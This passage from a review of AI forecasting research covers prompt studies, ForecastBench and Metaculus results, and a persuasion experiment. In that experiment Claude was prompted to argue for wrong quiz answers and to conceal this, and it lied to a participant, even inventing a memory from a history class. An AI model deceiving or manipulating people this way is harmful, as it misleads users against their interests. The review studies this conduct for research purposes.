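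The nine successful collaborators are the study's best evidence for a lasting human contribution, but that evidence is weak. Their lead over the models was not statistically significant (p = .06), and Ming sorted people into types afterwards instead of assigning them a way of working. They also worked in teams, so their nine results are not independent. The market's score of 0.035 was slightly better than theirs, although Ming writes that they matched or exceeded it.

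Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, offer a reason why such gains are hard to get. They consider a person who does not know how accurate a model is and wants a rule for using its advice that is sure to help. If the model's errors tend to run opposite to the person's, and the model has at least some known minimum of skill, the person can guarantee a gain by moving a little towards the model's answer. If the two tend to err in the same direction, a guaranteed gain requires a better model or a worse human forecaster, and using the model comes closer to replacing the person's judgement than to adding to it. In real forecasting data, Byun and Wilder found that people's and models' errors ran in the same direction. Asking the models to look for factors that others had missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

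So the chess comparison may already hold for an ordinary person with a good model, but in 2025 markets, which pool many people's knowledge, could still improve an AI forecast. Some researchers doubt that the last stage will come. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error is unavoidable. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses their argument.

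### Claude against paid persuaders

By then, Schoenegger had helped test how well a model could persuade people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people paid to persuade. The team revised and retitled the paper in 2026, and Schoenegger is now one of its eight joint first authors.

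Of the experiment's 1,242 participants, 888 took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and 354 acted as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, while the others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Claude. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

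The quiz mixed trivia, questions that paired a real answer with an invented one, and forecasts such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a given day. Claude received the correct answers to the first two kinds. For the forecasts, it received only a recent trend and had to treat the outcome it thought most likely as correct. Its prompt described the exercise as a game its partner had consented to, and instructed it never to admit that it was arguing for a wrong answer. Claude complied, telling one person that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*, not the *Beagle*, and that it remembered this from a history class.

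| | Claude | Paid humans |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Followed when arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed when arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Quiz accuracy, persuader arguing for right answers | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Quiz accuracy, persuader arguing for wrong answers | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Because the researchers assigned right and wrong answers at random, someone who ignored the persuader would still have agreed with it about half the time. Claude therefore raised agreement by roughly 17 percentage points and the human persuaders by roughly 10. People followed Claude more often than the human persuaders in every comparison, and each difference was statistically significant. The overall figures combine three kinds of question, so they don't show how easily Claude could change people's forecasts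 alone.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, while the humans' success stayed level. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude was arguing against, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Quiz takers with human partners showed no such drop. Those paired with Claude may have learned to distrust it, but the analysis was exploratory, and Claude also repeated the same rhetorical devices more than the human persuaders did.

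A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gave a weaker result. People followed the model 62.6% of the time and human persuaders 59.3% of the time on comparable questions, a difference that could be chance (p = .07). The model was significantly more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers. The researchers reused the human results from the first study, so people were not randomly assigned to a human or DeepSeek.

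Liu and colleagues also looked for what made Claude persuasive. Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders and used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "definitely" and "absolutely". In a statistical analysis, the certainty words accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage. But the researchers did not vary the wording at random, so these words may only accompany something else that persuades people. DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

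### How far does Claude's advantage extend?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the Claude experiment with six other studies, for a total of 17,422 participants, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Results varied widely between studies, many of which used much older models such as GPT-3. Most of the variation was explained by three factors together: the model, the subject, and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. Seven studies are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

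The Claude experiment is some evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about persuasion. Quiz takers chose wrong answers, which cost them money, more often when Claude argued for those answers than when a paid human persuader did. But the prediction is about trained people, and the human persuaders were ordinary online participants.

### Why did one bad assistant help and the other do harm?

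Dishonesty does not explain the difference, because both prompts told the model to conceal what it was doing. The warnings participants received do not explain it either. The quiz takers knew their partner might mislead them, while the forecasters thought the noisy model was an ordinary assistant, which should have made it more dangerous.

A more important difference is whether the model had the correct answer. On most quiz questions, Claude had it and argued against it. The noisy GPT-4 was forecasting events in December that had not happened yet, so its forecasts could be extreme but could not be deliberately aimed away from the truth. Asking for numerical forecasts also limited the harm from bad advice. With two options, following bad advice means getting the question wrong, but a forecast that is 46% too high can still be much better than a person's own guess. The quiz takers also had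 more accuracy to lose, since they got 70% right by themselves, while many of the forecasters seem to have had little idea of the right order of magnitude.

Claude also argued for a particular answer on every question, whereas the forecasters could ask their assistant one thing and then ignore it.

Finally, the two studies measured harm against different baselines. The quiz takers did worse than people working alone, but the forecasting experiment had no such group and compared the noisy assistant with a weak chatbot. The noisy assistant looked helpful in that comparison when results were averaged, but wild guesses dominated the average. When the median was used and the Bitcoin question was excluded, the noisy assistant also did harm.

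## What makes AI forecasts more accurate, and how good are they now?

In both tournament studies, Schoenegger and his co-authors told the models to act as superforecasters. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Cameron Jones, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers tested whether such instructions make any difference. They found that rewording a prompt rarely improved accuracy, and that some sensible-sounding advice made it worse.

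### Thirty-eight prompts

The researchers gave 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, and the models' training data ended in July 2024 or earlier, so the models could not have learned the answers.

The control prompt contained only a request for a probability. The other 37 prompts added to it or changed it. One began with the question "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" Another included a statement that the forecast mattered personally to the user and ended with "please do not let me down on this!" For each question and model, the researchers subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from the other prompt's score, so a negative number means an improvement.

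| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler test |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Step back to a general principle | −0.011 | −0.015* |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Superforecaster persona (short) | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033* | +0.028* |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed significant after correcting for the number of prompts. The researchers preregistered both analyses. The main one accounts for differences in question difficulty. The simpler one treats every forecast as separate evidence, even though four models answered the same 100 questions, so it overstates the certainty of small gains.

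The main analysis probably understates the evidence for the better prompts, because the researchers seem to have applied the correction twice. For the frequency prompt, the paper reports p-values of .13 before correction and .77 after, but the test statistic of −2.56 implies about .01 before and .13 after. The conclusion still holds, since .13 is not significant. But even with a single correction, a gain had to reach roughly 0.016 to be significant, so the study rules out large benefits from these prompts better than small ones.

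The two prompts that reduced accuracy are easier to interpret. The Bayesian prompt told the models to begin with a prior probability and update it on the details of the question. Schoenegger and his co-authors suggest that the models imitated the form of this reasoning without doing it. The forecasts fit that account. The average forecast was 13 percentage points away from 50% with the control prompt and 20 points away with the Bayesian prompt. Moving further from 50% improves the Brier score only if the forecaster has some idea which way to move. Going by the published averages and spreads, the shift would have worsened the score by about 0.027 if the models had gained no insight from the prompt, which is close to how much it actually worsened. Step-by-step reasoning also moved the forecasts further from 50%, but the score improved slightly.

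In a second study, the researchers tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. They combined the more promising prompts from the first study, generated others with OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools, and adapted several from published research. No prompt reliably helped, and the best improved the score by only 0.009. This is fairly strong evidence, because the combined prompts drew on ones that had already done well on these questions. A long superforecaster persona, adapted from the 2024 ensemble study, changed the score by 0.002. The only significant effect in the main analysis came from a prompt written by superforecasters, and it worsened the score by 0.023.

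A different persona therefore probably wouldn't have changed the earlier tournament results much, although the study didn't include the 2023 version of GPT-4. It also gave the models no search tools. In the first study, their average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, not far below the 0.25 that constant 50% answers would score. Advice on how to weigh evidence may help more when a model has evidence to use. Newer models have since replaced all six.

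### Letting a model write the prompts

*Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting*, by Benjamin Wilson and the forum user christian (2025), describes a Metaculus test that did include news. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 prompts, and a program scored each one on 112 questions. Gemini then altered and combined the five best to make the next batch, and repeated this until there were 100 prompts. Metaculus then compared the best prompts with its standard prompt on 230 other questions.

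On the scale Metaculus used, answering 50% to every question scores 0 and matching the human crowd perfectly scores 38.8. The small model GPT-4.1-nano improved from −6.4 with the standard prompt to 11.7 with the better of its new prompts. GPT-4.1 rose from 15.0 to 21.5, though the margins of error overlap, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 20.3 to 18.1. The prompts developed for GPT-4.1 also helped two other OpenAI models but not Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1. Schoenegger and his colleagues averaged over models from three companies, so they could have missed any prompts that help only one company's models.

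The test measured agreement with the crowd, not accuracy. Metaculus entered GPT-4.1 in a live tournament in autumn 2025, where it earned 2.8 points per question with the optimised prompt and 4.7 with the standard one, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Yet in spring 2026 the version with the optimised prompt came seventh among 65 bots that Metaculus ran itself, ahead of some newer models. Given these mixed results, the optimised prompt's advantage is probably small.

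Prompts that make forecasts less accurate are easier to find than prompts that help. Those with "Bayesian" in their names did badly in the Metaculus tests too. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models forecast less accurately when the prompt asked for a fictional narrative instead of a direct prediction, even with the same news articles.

### News, training and better models

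Access to news makes a much bigger difference than wording. For *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early system that retrieved relevant articles before making a forecast. They also had a model reason about past questions in several ways, kept the reasoning that led to better forecasts than the human crowd's, and trained a new model on it. The full system came close to the crowd's accuracy.

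Later systems search in several steps, using what they find to decide what to look for next. In tests of *AIA Forecaster*, this worked better than a single round of searching. Without search, the system's Brier score on live questions was 3.6 times as high.

Adjusting forecasts after the model produces them can also make them more accurate. Platt scaling fits a formula to a system's past forecasts and their outcomes, then uses it to move new forecasts towards or away from 50%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this lowered the Brier scores of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, a slightly larger improvement than the best prompt produced in Schoenegger's study.

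Another approach is to train a model on questions whose outcomes are known. Schoenegger co-wrote two 2025 papers on this with Turtel, Franklin and others. Such training has brought small, freely available models close to an older generation of commercial ones. Mantic, the London forecasting company, used it to raise the open model gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus's scale, about level with Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic measured this gain on past questions, so it is less certain than a result on live questions.

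The clearest evidence on the models themselves comes from the bots that Metaculus runs with nearly identical prompts. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 11.3 points per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.9 when it did more reasoning before answering and 6.2 when it did less, and GPT-5.2 showed a similar difference. The margins of error are three or four points, so the exact order is uncertain.

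For a while, a bot needed little more than a strong model to do well. One such bot, using o1 and a news summary, won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of these simple bots reached the top ten. Specialised systems had overtaken them by adding more searches, repeated forecasts and corrections. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that these additions improve forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025, the five best specialised systems beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month.

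That estimate is probably too high, because it relies on the top five systems, and luck affects which systems finish on top. It also combines the effects of everything their makers added, so it doesn't show which additions mattered. Surveys of bot makers don't settle this. Prize winners called a model about 28 times per question and other entrants 7 times, but the winners may also have been more careful in other ways. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the ten best-placed survey respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later model, so the leaders had strong models as well as elaborate systems.

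### How AI caught up on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the longest-running comparison of AI with superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and temperatures. The other half are "market" questions, which come from Metaculus, Polymarket and similar sites and more often concern one-off events. For these, forecasters can see the site's probability as it stood ten days before the deadline.

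In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions and beat the best model of the time (p < .001). By October 2025, GPT-4.5 still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better), and the Forecasting Research Institute projected that models would match them in late 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028).

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that leading AI systems had probably matched superforecasters' accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast. The institute tested whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters and could not rule out equal accuracy (p = .41 for Cassi, .16 and .15 for two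 systems from xAI, and .14 for one from Google DeepMind). The last three results are also consistent with those systems being modestly less accurate.

ForecastBench now publishes its results as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Perfect forecasts score 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. The economist Tim Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. These correspond to adjusted Brier scores of about 0.097 for both superforecasters and the AI, and 0.138 for ordinary people.

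The adjustment for difficulty matters because the AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions. The institute warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and said it would collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also objected that AI systems might just be copying the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who copied the displayed price on every market question would score 70.9. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, so most of their apparent skill came from the price.

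Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who could also see the market prices, scored 75.6. Both did better than copying the market prices, but Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is not reliable. Dominus compared both sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Cassi's Brier score was better than the market's by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was better by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). The superforecasters' margin is based on only 57 questions.

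Scores from different months are also hard to compare. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI 75.8. By August, a harder pool of questions had lowered the whole scale, and the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6 even though their forecasts had not changed.

### Results against current forecasters

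Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots at the same time. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and compares this bot team with the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

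| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference could easily be due to chance (p = .935). In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.9 to +2.4, so the professionals could have had a modest advantage, but one as large as in 2025 is very unlikely. These results are better evidence of near parity than ForecastBench's because both teams worked on the same questions at the same time.

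The best individual people still did better than the best individual bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, down from nine in spring. Combining the bots' forecasts seems to have made up the difference, but only when Metaculus chose good bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and AI systems, provides similar evidence. Astral Codex Ten reported that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the forecasting company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. Each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the rankings. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer cup.

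In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he considered them close to top human performance. He still thinks that models generally have worse judgement than people, who learn from experience how things tend to go, but he now considers such judgement less important to forecasting. In his view, people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do, and an AI can do much of this analysis. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest in its success, but he also describes the cup results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

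### Conditional and long-range questions

These contests mostly ask whether something will happen within weeks or months, but decision-makers often need to know what would happen if they did one thing instead of another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is preparing a new test.

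Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. For example, a recession might make voters turn to the opposition. A forecaster could then correctly predict a weak economy if the opposition wins, even though its victory would not have caused it. Researchers can't rerun an election to check, so the institute is experimenting with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

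Progress in AI itself has also been hard to predict. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it then did. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but he notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

Hardly any forecasts about the distant future can be scored yet. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. All three could be making the same mistake, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.
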